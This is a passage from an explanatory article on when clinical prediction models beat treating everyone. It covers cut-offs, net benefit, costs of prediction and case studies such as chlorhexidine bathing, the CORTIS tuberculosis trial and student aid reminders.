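Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* contrasts a "high-risk" strategy, which protects susceptible individuals, with a population strategy, which tries to control the causes of disease across the whole population. He was thinking more of changes in diet and habits than of giving everyone a drug. He acknowledged that focusing on people at high risk can make better use of limited resources and improve the balance of benefit and harm for each person treated.

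The prevention paradox is therefore a reason to doubt that a high cut-off will prevent most cases, but it doesn't by itself justify treat-all. Hingorani and colleagues consider a plan to offer mammograms to women aged 40 whose polygenic score for breast cancer is in roughly the top 2.5%. Of 100,000 women, the score would flag 2,570, of whom 108 would develop breast cancer. Another 1,430 cases would arise among the 97,430 women it didn't flag. The plan would miss most cases, but the unflagged women's risk is only about 1.5%, compared with 2.4% for the average woman of 50, the age from which screening programmes offer mammograms to all women. If screening is only just worthwhile at 2.4%, most of the unflagged 40-year-olds should wait, however many cases they account for.

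### The best cut-off for 1,000 people

A score with an AUC of 0.64 has 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity when the cut-off is halfway between the two peaks. The flag in the 1,000-person example could be this score with that cut-off. At a burden of £10 per person, which makes the treatment threshold 5%, the flag did £2,200 worse than treat-all. With a better cut-off, the same score can do better than treat-all.

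Finding it requires the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the cases' curve at a given score divided by the height of the non-cases' curve. Multiplying the odds in the whole population by this ratio gives the odds for a person with that score. The overall rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the threshold is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The best cut-off is therefore the score at which the likelihood ratio is

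(1/19) / (1/9) = 9/19, or about 0.47.

People should go untreated only if their score cuts their odds of being a case by more than half. With this score, that includes only people who score more than 1.22 standard deviations below the peak of the non-cases' distribution.

About 104 of the 1,000 people score that low, including four future cases. Leaving all 104 untreated saves £1,042 but loses the £200 benefit of treating each future case, a total of £841 using the unrounded number of cases. Using the score gains about £200 more than treating everyone, which is only 2% of the £10,000 that treat-all gains. The same calculation for stronger scores gives the following results.

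| AUC | Cases caught at a 5% false positive rate | People left untreated at the best cut-off | Gain over treat-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 13% | 104 | £200 |
| 0.75 | 24% | 352 | £1,400 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 630 | £4,400 |
| 0.96 | 80% | 749 | £6,300 |

A perfect model would leave 900 people untreated and gain £9,000.

A free, well-calibrated score used at the right cut-off can't do worse than treat-all on average, but it may gain almost nothing. If the burden fell to £2, the threshold would be 1%, and a score would have to lower someone's odds by a factor of 11 to change the decision. With an AUC of 0.64, practically nobody would score that low.

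The same score is much more useful at a burden of £20, where it gains £3,600 over both simple strategies, as the flag does. Hingorani and colleagues give 80% detection at a 5% false positive rate as an example of clinically useful performance. This score detects only 13% at that false positive rate, but it is still well worth using at a £20 burden. Their figures are good evidence that polygenic scores separate people poorly, but not that every such score is useless.

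A more direct test of a score's usefulness is how many people it moves across the treatment threshold. For coronary artery disease at age 50, a polygenic score at the 2.5th centile implies a ten-year risk of about 1.8%, compared with 3.3% at the 25th centile, 6.3% at the 75th and 11% at the 97.5th. If a treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 1%, nearly everyone should have it whatever their score. If the threshold is 5%, the score divides the population roughly in half.

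### Choosing the wrong cut-off

Researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For two bell curves of equal width, this cut-off is midway between their peaks. The likelihood ratio there is 1, so a person's risk equals the overall rate. This cut-off is the best choice only for a decision-maker whose risk threshold for treatment also equals the overall rate.

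A formula from Millard and colleagues shows that this holds for other shapes of curve as well. On a plot of sensitivity against the false positive rate, points with the same net benefit lie on a line with slope

[*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − π) / π],

where *t* is the threshold and π the overall outcome rate. Points with the same sum of sensitivity and specificity lie on a line with slope 1. The two slopes match only when *t* equals π. In the example, *t* is 5% and π is 10%, and using the midpoint instead of the best cut-off costs £2,400 per 1,000 people.

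The sum of sensitivity and specificity can also make two very different policies look about equally good. *Modelling a two-stage adult population screen for autosomal dominant familial hypercholesterolaemia* considers screening for an inherited condition that causes high cholesterol. A laboratory would measure LDL cholesterol and then sequence the genes of everyone above a cut-off. A cut-off of 5.0 mmol/L would find 35% of cases with a false positive rate of 7%, and a cut-off of 4.0 mmol/L would find 65% with a false positive rate of 35%. The sum is 128% at the higher cut-off and 130% at the lower one. But in a population of 100,000 adults with 347 cases, the higher cut-off would require sequencing about 58 samples for each case found. The lower one would require about 28,000 more samples in total, or roughly 270 for each additional case.

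### Problems with the data

A score that ranks people equally well in two populations may be well calibrated in only one of them. Suppose a hospital uses the score from the 1,000-person example and treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%, but 20% of its patients will have the outcome, rather than 10%. The AUC is still 0.64, but the predictions are too low. The untreated patients, about 97 in every 1,000, have a risk of 8.6% instead of the predicted 4%, and the hospital does about £700 worse than if it treated everyone. If only 5% of its patients will have the outcome, the predictions are too high and the hospital treats nearly everyone. It gains about £660 over treating everyone, but could gain £1,900 by adjusting the predictions to its own patients.

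The outcome rate can vary a lot even within one country. A polygenic score at the 97.5th centile implies an 11% risk of coronary artery disease at age 50 but 4% at age 40. Anyone using such a score needs to know how common the outcome is among people like those they intend to treat.

A case-control study doesn't provide that information. Researchers recruit some people who have had the outcome and some who haven't, often in similar numbers, so the proportion of cases depends on how they recruit. If they recruited equal numbers, 60% of the people flagged by the signal in the 1,000-person example would be cases, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in the population. Pepe and colleagues point out that estimating the risk among flagged people requires either a study whose proportion of cases matches the population's or an outside estimate of how common the outcome is.

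Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the proportion of cases, but a study can still overestimate them if its participants are unrepresentative. In *How to read a paper*, Greenhalgh advises researchers to validate tests in an appropriate spectrum of people. If a study of the example score used unusually healthy volunteers as its non-cases, and their scores averaged half a standard deviation lower than ordinary non-cases' scores, the AUC would rise from 0.64 to 0.76. The score would then look more useful than it would be in practice, where doctors have to distinguish future cases from ordinary patients.

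Existing treatment can have the opposite effect and make a good score look weak. Suppose doctors already treat all 420 flagged people in the 1,000-person example, preventing a third of their outcomes. The flagged group then has 40 outcomes instead of 60, so its observed rate falls from 14.3% to 9.5% and the model's sensitivity appears to fall from 60% to 50%. If treatment prevented half of the outcomes, the rate would be 7.1%, almost the same as the 6.9% among the unflagged. A researcher who ignored treatment would conclude that the model was useless, and doctors who relied on that conclusion might stop treating the people who were benefiting most.

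Dropping treated people from the data may not solve the problem, because doctors' reasons for leaving the others untreated may be related to risk. In observational data, including treatment as a variable in the model tends to lead to fewer wrong decisions than ignoring it or dropping treated people. This requires good records of who was treated and of the risk factors that influenced the choice.

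Existing treatment is less of a problem for the comparison between the model and treat-all, because that comparison depends on the risk among unflagged people. If doctors treated only flagged people, the observed rate in the unflagged group is its rate without treatment. If they also treated some unflagged people, as in the Swiss hospitals, the group's risk without treatment was probably higher than the observed rate, which would make the case for treating everyone stronger than it looks.

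## Counting what prediction itself costs

The comparisons so far have left out the cost of prediction. At a burden of £16 a head, the model in the 1,000-person example gains £1,280 more than treat-all. All 1,000 people need a prediction, including the 580 who then go untreated, so a price of £1.28 per prediction cancels that advantage. At any higher price, it is better to treat everyone.

### What a prediction can be worth

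A prediction is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. The value of information is the expected result of the best decision with it, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. In the 1,000-person example, the flag is worth nothing at a burden of £10 or £30, because the best decision is the same for flagged and unflagged people. At £20, where the model's advantage peaks, a prediction is worth up to £3.60 a person.

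C. S. Peirce's 1884 formula for the average profit from a prediction concerned tornado forecasts. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) points out that he did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions even without a forecast. There, a forecast is useful only for the precautions it makes unnecessary, just as a model used instead of treat-all is useful only for the treatments it avoids.

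We can value an improvement to a model in the same way. At a burden of £10, raising a score's AUC from 0.64 to 0.75 increases its gain over treat-all from £200 to £1,400 per 1,000 people. A blood test that did this would be worth adding only if it cost no more than £1.20 a person.

Some predictions have drawbacks that are hard to express in money, such as an unpleasant examination. Net benefit offers another way to weigh them. At a burden of £16, the model's advantage over treat-all is equivalent to one extra true positive for every 144 people assessed. The decision-maker can then judge whether treating one more future case justifies examining 144 people.

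### When to predict and when to treat without predicting

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their treatment threshold to include testing. They derived two thresholds, which divide patients into three zones. Below the testing threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where the doctor should use the result to decide whether to treat.

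Let *p* be the risk before the prediction, *c* the burden of treatment, and *b* the net value of treating a future case, which is *rL* − *c*. Let *k* be the cost of one prediction, including any harm it does. Compared with treating no one, predicting gains *b* for each flagged case and loses *c* for each flagged non-case. The testing threshold is the risk at which the expected gain equals *k*:

*p* = [(1 − specificity) × *c* + *k*] / [(1 − specificity) × *c* + sensitivity × *b*].

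Compared with treating everyone, predicting saves *c* for each unflagged non-case and loses *b* for each unflagged case. The test-treatment threshold is the risk at which the expected saving equals *k*:

*p* = [specificity × *c* − *k*] / [specificity × *c* + (1 − sensitivity) × *b*].

In the 1,000-person example, a burden of £16 makes *b* £184. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay at 60% whatever the outcome rate, the thresholds are as follows.

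| Cost of one prediction | Treat no one if the risk is below | Treat everyone if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| £1 | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| £2 | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| £2.94 | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The example population has a risk of 10%, so the model is worth using at £1 but not at £2. At £1.28 the test-treatment threshold is 10%. Above £2.94 the middle zone disappears, and the model isn't worth using for any population.

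A very accurate test is worth ordering over a much wider middle range of probabilities. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a clot in a deep vein. Anticlotting treatment lowers the risk of death from 10% to 2% if there is a clot, but carries a 1% risk of fatal bleeding if there isn't. Without further tests, the doctor should treat when the probability of a clot is above 11.1%. Venography, an X-ray of the veins, would show whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. Compared with no treatment, it saves eight lives per 100 patients with a clot, so it is worth the risk when the probability of a clot is above 0.2/8, or 2.5%. Compared with immediate treatment, it saves one life per 100 patients without a clot, so it is worth the risk when the probability of no clot is above 0.2/1, or 20%. The doctor should therefore order venography when the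 probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

If venography were only as accurate as the flag in the 1,000-person example, it would never be worth a 0.2% risk of death. Testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold, and here the first would be 11.5% and the second 10.5%.

The zones also shift with the urgency of treatment. A 2023 review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describes a South African survey in which clinicians chose whether to test, treat or do neither for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable inpatient, their answers implied a treatment threshold of about 80%. Given that threshold and a rapid genetic test, clinicians should treat without testing only if the probability of tuberculosis is above 97%.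 For an unstable inpatient, the implied treatment threshold was 3.4%, and clinicians should treat without testing above 23%. These calculations leave out the cost of the test. Including it would narrow both testing zones.

A model's evaluation can easily omit this cost too. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a cost of 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a treated one, 5 for an unneeded intervention and zero for applying the model. With these costs, the best cut-off is a risk of 5.9%. Adding a cost for applying the model wouldn't change that cut-off, because the cost would be the same for everyone assessed, whether they fall above or below it. It would make the model less attractive compared with treat-all and treat-none, which need no predictions.

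### Costs beyond the price of a test

Even a model that uses data already in a patient's record costs money, because someone has to install it, check its output and make sure that flagged people receive treatment. *Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care* (Morse, Bagley and Shah, 2020) calls deployment cost an underappreciated barrier to success. In the 1,000-person example, the model has a £1,280 advantage at a burden of £16, and any one of the following would cancel it.

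| Cost | How it enters the sum | Amount that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | A cost for each of the 1,000 people assessed | About two minutes each, at £40 an hour |
| Upkeep | The yearly cost divided by the number of people assessed in a year | £20,000 a year for 15,600 people |
| Delay | A smaller benefit for the 60 flagged cases, worth £12,000 in all | Loss of 11% of the benefit |
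| Flagged people who go untreated | £12.57 for each person | 102 of the 420 |
| Unflagged people treated by mistake | £2.21 for each person | All 580 |

Missing a flagged person costs nearly six times as much as treating an unflagged one by mistake. If the programme treats unflagged people by mistake, the worst outcome is that it treats everyone after paying for predictions it didn't use. If predictions cost 50p each and the programme misses one flagged person in ten, these smaller losses together use up £1,028 of the £1,280.

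Upkeep includes checking the model's calibration and correcting it when it drifts. The cost per person is lower in a large programme, so a model that is worthwhile for a national health service may be too expensive for one hospital.

Even a correct prediction can be delivered badly. *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, a study of sepsis alerts, notes that staff may not respond when an alert goes to the wrong person, uses outdated data or repeats an earlier one.

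People can also leave before treatment is complete. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated a plan at Stanford Hospital to use predictions of death within a year to select patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became too ill to decide for themselves. In the best case, every suitable flagged patient had the conversation. If the conversations took two days on average to complete, early discharge alone would reduce the benefit to about 75% of the best case, because 57% of hospital stays lasted three days or less. Adding a 10% refusal rate and a limit of three conversations a day reduced it to 66%. Following up patients after discharge, and reaching half of those missed, raised it to 76%.

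The Stanford model, which had an AUC of 0.86 when judged against a palliative care nurse's assessments, looks worthwhile even at 66%. On the researchers' cost figures, the model would save about $1,400 per patient in the best case compared with offering the conversation to no one, while offering it to everyone would save only about $120. At 66%, the weak model in the 1,000-person example would gain about £3,500 instead of £5,280, which is less than the £4,000 from treat-all. Some losses, such as refusals, would reduce the gain from treat-all too, so the comparison should count only losses that are larger under targeting.

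### Antiseptic bathing in general hospital wards

Whether targeting is worthwhile can depend on how many people the targeted programme reaches. Washing hospital patients with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, removes skin bacteria that might otherwise enter the blood. *Chlorhexidine versus routine bathing to prevent multidrug-resistant organisms and all-cause bloodstream infections* (Huang, Septimus and colleagues, 2019) reports the ABATE trial, which tested universal chlorhexidine bathing in the general wards of 53 American hospitals. Some hospitals bathed every patient with chlorhexidine daily and also gave mupirocin, an antibiotic nose ointment, to known carriers of the resistant bacterium MRSA. The other hospitals continued to use ordinary soap.

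Among about 340,000 patients, universal bathing reduced bloodstream infections by only 6%, which was not statistically significant. In a separate analysis of patients with central venous catheters and similar devices, which give bacteria a route into the body, infections fell by 32% relative to ordinary care.

Having a device is a much stronger predictor than the Padua score. In the hospitals that continued ordinary care, 10% of patients had a device, and these patients had 56% of the bloodstream infections. Their risk was about 2.7%, compared with 0.23% for everyone else.

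The evidence that chlorhexidine bathing works for patients with devices is weaker than a planned trial result would be. *The impending pandemic of resistant organisms* points out that it comes from a post hoc analysis of a trial that missed its primary outcome. The finding held after correction for the number of subgroups and outcomes examined, but the trial did not test bathing only these patients. Every patient in the intervention hospitals used chlorhexidine, so patients with devices may have benefited partly from fewer bacteria on other people and on staff members' hands.

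*Universal vs Targeted Chlorhexidine Bathing and Nasal Decolonization in Hospitalized Patients* (James, Stout and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial's data to model three strategies. In the base case, 12.5% of patients had a device. Costs include bathing products and treating infections.

| Strategy | Bloodstream infections per 1,000 admissions | Cost per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bathing | 6.6 | $232,100 |
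| Chlorhexidine for patients with devices | 5.9 | $210,000 |
| Chlorhexidine for everyone | 5.8 | $219,900 |

Both antiseptic strategies prevented infections and saved money compared with ordinary bathing. Universal bathing prevented 0.082 more infections per 1,000 admissions than targeted bathing and cost $9,900 more, or about $119,700 per additional infection prevented. James and colleagues assumed that those paying for care would spend up to $25,000 to prevent an infection, so they favoured targeting.

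Valuing the additional infections at $25,000 each reduces the advantage of targeting to about $7,850 per 1,000 admissions, or nearly $8 per admission. The listed costs don't include the extra time staff would spend identifying the right patients and bringing them the right washcloths. At $40 an hour, 12 minutes of this work per admission would cancel the advantage. Checking for a device probably takes less than that, but staff also have to bring the right supplies every day of a six- or seven-day stay.

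The study's main inputs include a treatment effect only for patients with devices, so universal bathing's small health advantage seems to come mostly from reaching more of these patients. Adherence to universal bathing in the trial was just under 80%. James and colleagues assumed that adherence to targeted bathing would be 90% of that, or about 71%, because staff might have to order chlorhexidine specially instead of finding it in every room.

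The result depends on the 71% figure, which nobody measured. If only 40% of patients with devices received baths under targeting, universal bathing would cost hospitals less overall when each infection cost them at least $35,000. Universal bathing also did better as devices became more common, because a targeted programme then missed more high-risk patients and avoided fewer unnecessary baths.

Universal bathing was the better choice in about two thirds of the scenarios that James and colleagues explored from the payer's perspective, and in half from the hospital's. The base case had 12.5% of patients with devices and 71% adherence under targeting, the values in the explored ranges that most favoured targeting. The other scenarios went up to 50% with devices and down to 40% adherence. A typical general ward may well be close to the base case, so these results don't mean that universal bathing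 would be better in two thirds of hospitals.

The model leaves out two potentially important effects. Universal bathing might protect patients indirectly by reducing bacteria throughout a ward, which may help explain why it did better than targeting in intensive care. Universal bathing also exposes more patients to products that bacteria could become resistant to. About 70 patients per 1,000 would receive mupirocin under the universal strategy, compared with eight under the targeted one.

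### The cost of waiting for a better prediction

Decision-makers sometimes delay treatment to learn more about who needs it. Suppose the outcomes in the 1,000-person example occur evenly over a year, and a month of observation would provide a score with an AUC of 0.75. At a burden of £10, the score would gain about £1,400 over treat-all if it were available immediately. But a twelfth of the outcomes would occur during the month, and the benefit lost would be about the same amount. Waiting would therefore be no better than treating everyone at the start.

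Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, study this trade-off in a more general model. A planner can treat *B* of *N* people and must choose when to do so within *T* periods. Each person has a fixed probability of failing in any period, for instance by dropping out of school. In each period, the planner sees whether each remaining person shows a warning sign, which is more likely in people at higher risk. The planner treats the people who have shown the most warning signs, but can no longer help anyone who has already failed.

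Waiting improves the estimate of each remaining person's risk, but it can make it harder to rank those people by risk. People at very high risk are the easiest to identify and tend to fail first. Those who remain are more alike, so they are harder to rank.

For a treatment that prevents all later failures, Shirali and colleagues prove that waiting beyond a given period can help only if that period is earlier than

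*T*/2 + [*G*/4 + (*γ* + 1/*γ*)/4 + 1] × [(*γ* + 1) ln(*N*/*B*) + 1].

Here *G* is smaller when people's risks are more unequal. *γ* is greater than 1 and increases as warning signs become more common relative to failures. The limit comes earlier when inequality is high or the budget is large. If the budget covers everyone, ranking people serves no purpose and the planner should treat everyone at once.

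Shirali and colleagues conclude that a planner rarely needs to wait beyond the halfway point, but this is true only over long horizons. Their formula gives the latest time at which waiting might help. With enough resources for a tenth of the population, that limit is at least eight periods after *T*/2, so it rules nothing out unless there are more than 16 periods. The best time may also be much earlier than the limit. In a six-period example with a very small budget, waiting from the first period to the second helps only if *G* is above 2.

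They also simulated a programme that could spread its budget over several periods, using dropout rates from a long-running survey of American school students. Larger budgets again favoured earlier treatment. The students' risks came from real data, but the warning signs and the perfectly effective treatment were assumed, so the simulation can't show when a school should act.

The value of waiting depends partly on the model's assumptions that each person's risk stays constant, everyone costs the same to treat, and one person's failure doesn't affect anyone else's. Waiting could be more useful if risks rose sharply just before failure, because recent warning signs would be more informative. It would be less useful if treatment worked better when started early. Shirali and colleagues say their results alone do not favour early or late treatment in any particular setting.

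Their planner also has to choose whether to treat a person or wait. When a treatment can be stopped, a doctor can start it for everyone and withdraw it from people who turn out to be at low risk. This protects patients while the doctor gathers information, although the treatment may hide some warning signs. A single injection or an operation can't be withdrawn in this way, because its full burden comes at the start.

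## Checking that people at high risk are the people who benefit

In the 1,000-person example, treatment prevents one outcome in three among both flagged and unflagged people. Most risk-based treatment, including using the Padua score to allocate heparin, relies on the same assumption that treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, so a person at twice the risk benefits twice as much. But the treatment effect, the difference that treatment makes to a person's outcome, doesn't always rise in proportion to risk. For example, a drug may come too late for the people at highest risk, or work only on a mild form of the disease.

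The table shows how the example changes if the assumption fails in either direction. As before, each outcome costs £600. Without treatment, 60 of the 420 flagged people and 40 of the 580 unflagged people would have the outcome.

| Share of outcomes that treatment prevents | Outcomes prevented | Benefit per flagged person | Benefit per unflagged person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third in both groups | 20 flagged, 13 unflagged | £28.57 | £13.79 |
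| 20% in flagged people, 50% in unflagged | 12 flagged, 20 unflagged | £17.14 | £20.69 |
| 50% in flagged people, 10% in unflagged | 30 flagged, 4 unflagged | £42.86 | £4.14 |

If treatment is equally effective in flagged and unflagged people, using the model is best at a burden of £16, because only flagged people gain more than that. If treatment works less well in flagged people, treat-all is best at £16, and treating only unflagged people is best at £18. If treatment works much better in flagged people, using the model is best even at £10, where treat-all was best when the effects were equal. These cases would be hard to distinguish from a trial's average effect alone, because treating everyone prevents between 32 and 34 outcomes in all of them.

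If one group has *k* times the risk of another, it benefits more from treatment only if the proportional effect in that group is more than 1/*k* times as large. Flagged people in the example have about 2.1 times the risk of unflagged people, so they benefit less if the proportional effect among them is under 48% of the effect among the unflagged. Weak scores depend more heavily on the assumption than strong ones, because if a strong score separated people by a factor of ten, flagged people would benefit less only if the effect among them were less than a tenth as large.

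### A blood test for tuberculosis risk

Scriba, Fiore-Gartland and colleagues (2021), in *Biomarker-guided tuberculosis preventive therapy (CORTIS)*, tested whether preventive drugs work in people whom a blood test, RISK11, identifies as likely to develop tuberculosis. RISK11 measures the activity of 11 genes. The researchers screened 20,207 adult volunteers in five South African communities, and about 9% of those with a result tested positive. They enrolled 2,923 people and randomly assigned a third of the positive participants to weekly doses of isoniazid and rifapentine for 12 weeks. The analysis of prevention excluded 61 participants who already had tuberculosis at enrolment, most of them without symptoms.

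| Group | People enrolled | New cases over 15 months | Cases per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, treated | 375 | 6 | 1.94 |
| Positive, untreated | 764 | 14 | 2.09 |
| Negative, untreated | 1,784 | 10 | 0.80 |

Among untreated participants, those who tested positive developed tuberculosis at 2.6 times the rate of those who tested negative (95% interval 1.15 to 5.94). The AUC over 15 months was 0.63, about the same as for the score in the 1,000-person example, but it was 0.95 for cases that developed within six months. The drugs' estimated efficacy, the share of cases they prevented, was 7% (95% interval −145% to 65%).

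That interval ranges from preventing nearly two thirds of tuberculosis cases to more than doubling the rate, so the trial does not show that treatment fails in people who test positive. Its results are compatible with the one-third reduction assumed in the example, but not easily with the 80% efficacy the researchers assumed when planning the trial. They expected 33 new cases among positive participants and observed only 20, partly because fewer volunteers than expected tested positive.

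The trial also cannot show whether the drugs work less well in people who test positive than in people who test negative, because nobody who tested negative received them. Researchers would have to treat some people from each group to find this out, or to compare the blood test with treat-all.

The width of the interval matters a lot in practice. Untreated positive participants had a 2.6% risk of developing tuberculosis over 15 months. If the drugs prevented 65% of cases, a programme would have to test about 640 people and treat the roughly 60 who were positive to prevent one case. If the drugs prevented 7%, it would have to test about 5,900 people and treat about 550.

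Scriba and colleagues suggest that people who test positive may already be in an early stage of disease that these drugs can hold back but not eliminate. None of the 286 participants who completed the course developed tuberculosis in the first nine months, which fits this explanation. But only four developed it later, and people who complete a course of drugs may differ from those who don't.

Serious adverse events occurred in 5.3% of treated participants and 1.6% of untreated participants who had tested positive. The investigators judged all but two of the trial's serious adverse events to be unrelated to the drugs, and eight of the 20 people affected in the treated group had injuries. But if the drugs did cause the 3.7-point difference, they harmed more people than they could have helped, since even perfect drugs could have prevented only 2.6 cases per 100 people.

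### Reminders for students

Two trials with American students give clearer evidence, because they tested an intervention on people at all levels of risk. Students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year, and the trials tested text and email reminders among more than 53,000 community college students in New York (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023, *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*). Reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

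Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if only half of the students had received reminders. They used the control group to predict which students were least likely to apply without a reminder, and tried choosing those students. They also tried choosing students by the estimated effect of a reminder, using a causal forest. This method repeatedly divides people into groups that seem to respond differently and averages the results. They evaluated every rule on students whose data they had not used to build it.

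| Who receives reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students at highest risk of missing the deadline worked worse than sending them to students chosen at random. Some of the students least affected by reminders had dropped out of college. Athey and colleagues think that a weak prompt works best on people who are already close to applying.

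In the simpler model, a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor were 1.5, a reminder would raise a 5% chance of applying to 7%, a 50% chance to 60% and a 90% chance to 93%, so students in the middle would gain most. The share of missed deadlines it prevents would shrink as the risk of missing the deadline grows, from 31% among students with a 90% chance of applying to 20% among those with a 50% chance and about 2% among those with a 5% chance. This problem mainly affects common outcomes, because with rare ones such as blood clots, multiplying the odds by a constant is almost the same as multiplying the risk by it.

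The simpler model did better than the causal forest because effects are much harder to estimate than risks. Researchers can see whether a student without a reminder applied, but they never see the same student both with and without one. Even with about 25,000 students, the forest's estimates were noisy.

The college should probably remind everyone. Even the best rule for choosing half of the students would give up a quarter of the gain from reminding them all, or about 16 timely applications per 1,000 students. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that targeting would be of limited value here, because reminders are cheap and they found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone.

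### How an accurate model can make outcomes worse

Doctors sometimes use a poor prognosis as a reason to withhold treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, because the model predicts that they will die soon. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

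Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 70 of the first group still survive, but only 30 of the second. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

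A good model's AUC can also fall because the people it flags are treated effectively and so avoid the predicted outcome.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a policy harmful if it worsens outcomes for some group, without counting the burden of treatment. By that definition, replacing treat-all with the model in the 1,000-person example is harmful at any burden, because 13 unflagged people have outcomes that treatment would have prevented. But the model is the better choice when the burden is £16. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also argue that a model is useless for decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, because it can't have changed anyone's outcome, but such a model can still be useful if it spares people side effects. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed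 the same, but 100 patients would have avoided side effects from a treatment that wasn't prolonging their lives.

Accuracy alone cannot justify using a model to choose treatment. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ordinary outcome model predicts what will happen if doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. The best way to test the effect of using the model is a cluster trial, in which researchers randomly give some groups of doctors access to it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such trials are slow and expensive, but researchers can get some of the same information from trials of the treatment itself.

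### Using trial data to compare strategies

Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, use a model to predict each patient's risk with and without treatment, and take the difference as the patient's predicted benefit. They then choose a threshold, the smallest reduction in risk for which a patient would accept treatment. This is *c*/*L* in the earlier notation, the burden of treatment divided by the loss from the outcome.

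In a randomised trial, chance assigns some patients to the treatment the model would have recommended, so their outcomes show what would happen if doctors followed the model. Researchers can compare these outcomes with those of everyone in the treatment group, which show what would happen under treat-all.

Vickers and colleagues applied the method to pooled trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colorectal cancer, with a threshold of 5 percentage points. The table rearranges their results to show deaths or recurrences among patients above and below that threshold. The differences are calculated from unrounded rates.

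| Predicted benefit | With chemotherapy | Without chemotherapy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 points | 343 of 889 (38.6%) | 429 of 833 (51.5%) | 12.9 points |
| Below 5 points | 129 of 585 (22.1%) | 139 of 564 (24.6%) | 2.6 points |
| All patients | 472 of 1,474 (32.0%) | 568 of 1,397 (40.7%) | 8.6 points |

Following the model means treating the 889 patients in the top row and leaving the 564 in the middle row untreated. The combined event rate is 33.2%, compared with 32.0% under treat-all, but 39% fewer patients have chemotherapy. This has the same net benefit as sparing 16 of every 100 patients chemotherapy without any additional deaths or recurrences.

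Among patients below the threshold, chemotherapy reduced the risk by 2.6 points, less than the 5 points needed to make it worthwhile. An analyst who assumed that it reduced every patient's risk by the same proportion, about 21%, would have estimated a reduction of 5.2 points for these patients and found treat-all slightly better, which would have reversed the choice.

The evidence for the model is weaker than it appears from these figures. A rough 95% interval for the 2.6-point reduction runs from −2 to 7.5 points, so the true benefit could well be above the threshold. The model was also built from the same pooled trials, which probably makes it look better than it is.

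The best strategy also depends on the threshold. Treat-all was best at thresholds of 2 and 3 points, the model from 4 to 10, and treat-none from 12.5 upwards. At 2 points, using the model instead of treating everyone was as bad as one extra death or recurrence per 143 patients. Such low thresholds may be common. In a survey of breast cancer patients that Vickers and colleagues cite, half would accept additional treatment for a reduction of less than 5 points.

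### A weak model for knee pain

Guidelines recommend exercise and education for everyone with knee osteoarthritis, but many patients don't take part. In *Personalized Predictions for Changes in Knee Pain Among Patients With Osteoarthritis*, Rafiei, Das and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict how much each patient's pain would change, which they hoped would motivate patients. They used data on 10,216 people in a Danish programme of two education sessions and 12 exercise sessions. The model's prediction was off by more than 15 points on a 100-point pain scale for 42% of patients. Predicting the average improvement of about 14 points for everyone was off by that much for 49%.

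All of these patients took part in the programme, so the model predicts how their pain will change, not the effect of exercise. Someone whose pain gets slightly worse during the programme might have got much worse without it. If such a patient decides not to exercise because of the model's prediction, the prediction does harm even though it was correct.

In *To Implement or Not to Implement?* (2025), Baumbach, Hötzendorfer and Baumbach consider whether to offer the model to patients. They imagine 1,000 patients, half of whom would exercise without seeing a prediction. They assume that the model gives three quarters of patients a favourable prediction and is right about who benefits in three fifths of cases. They also assume that a favourable prediction persuades half of the reluctant patients to exercise, while an unfavourable one puts off two thirds of the willing patients.

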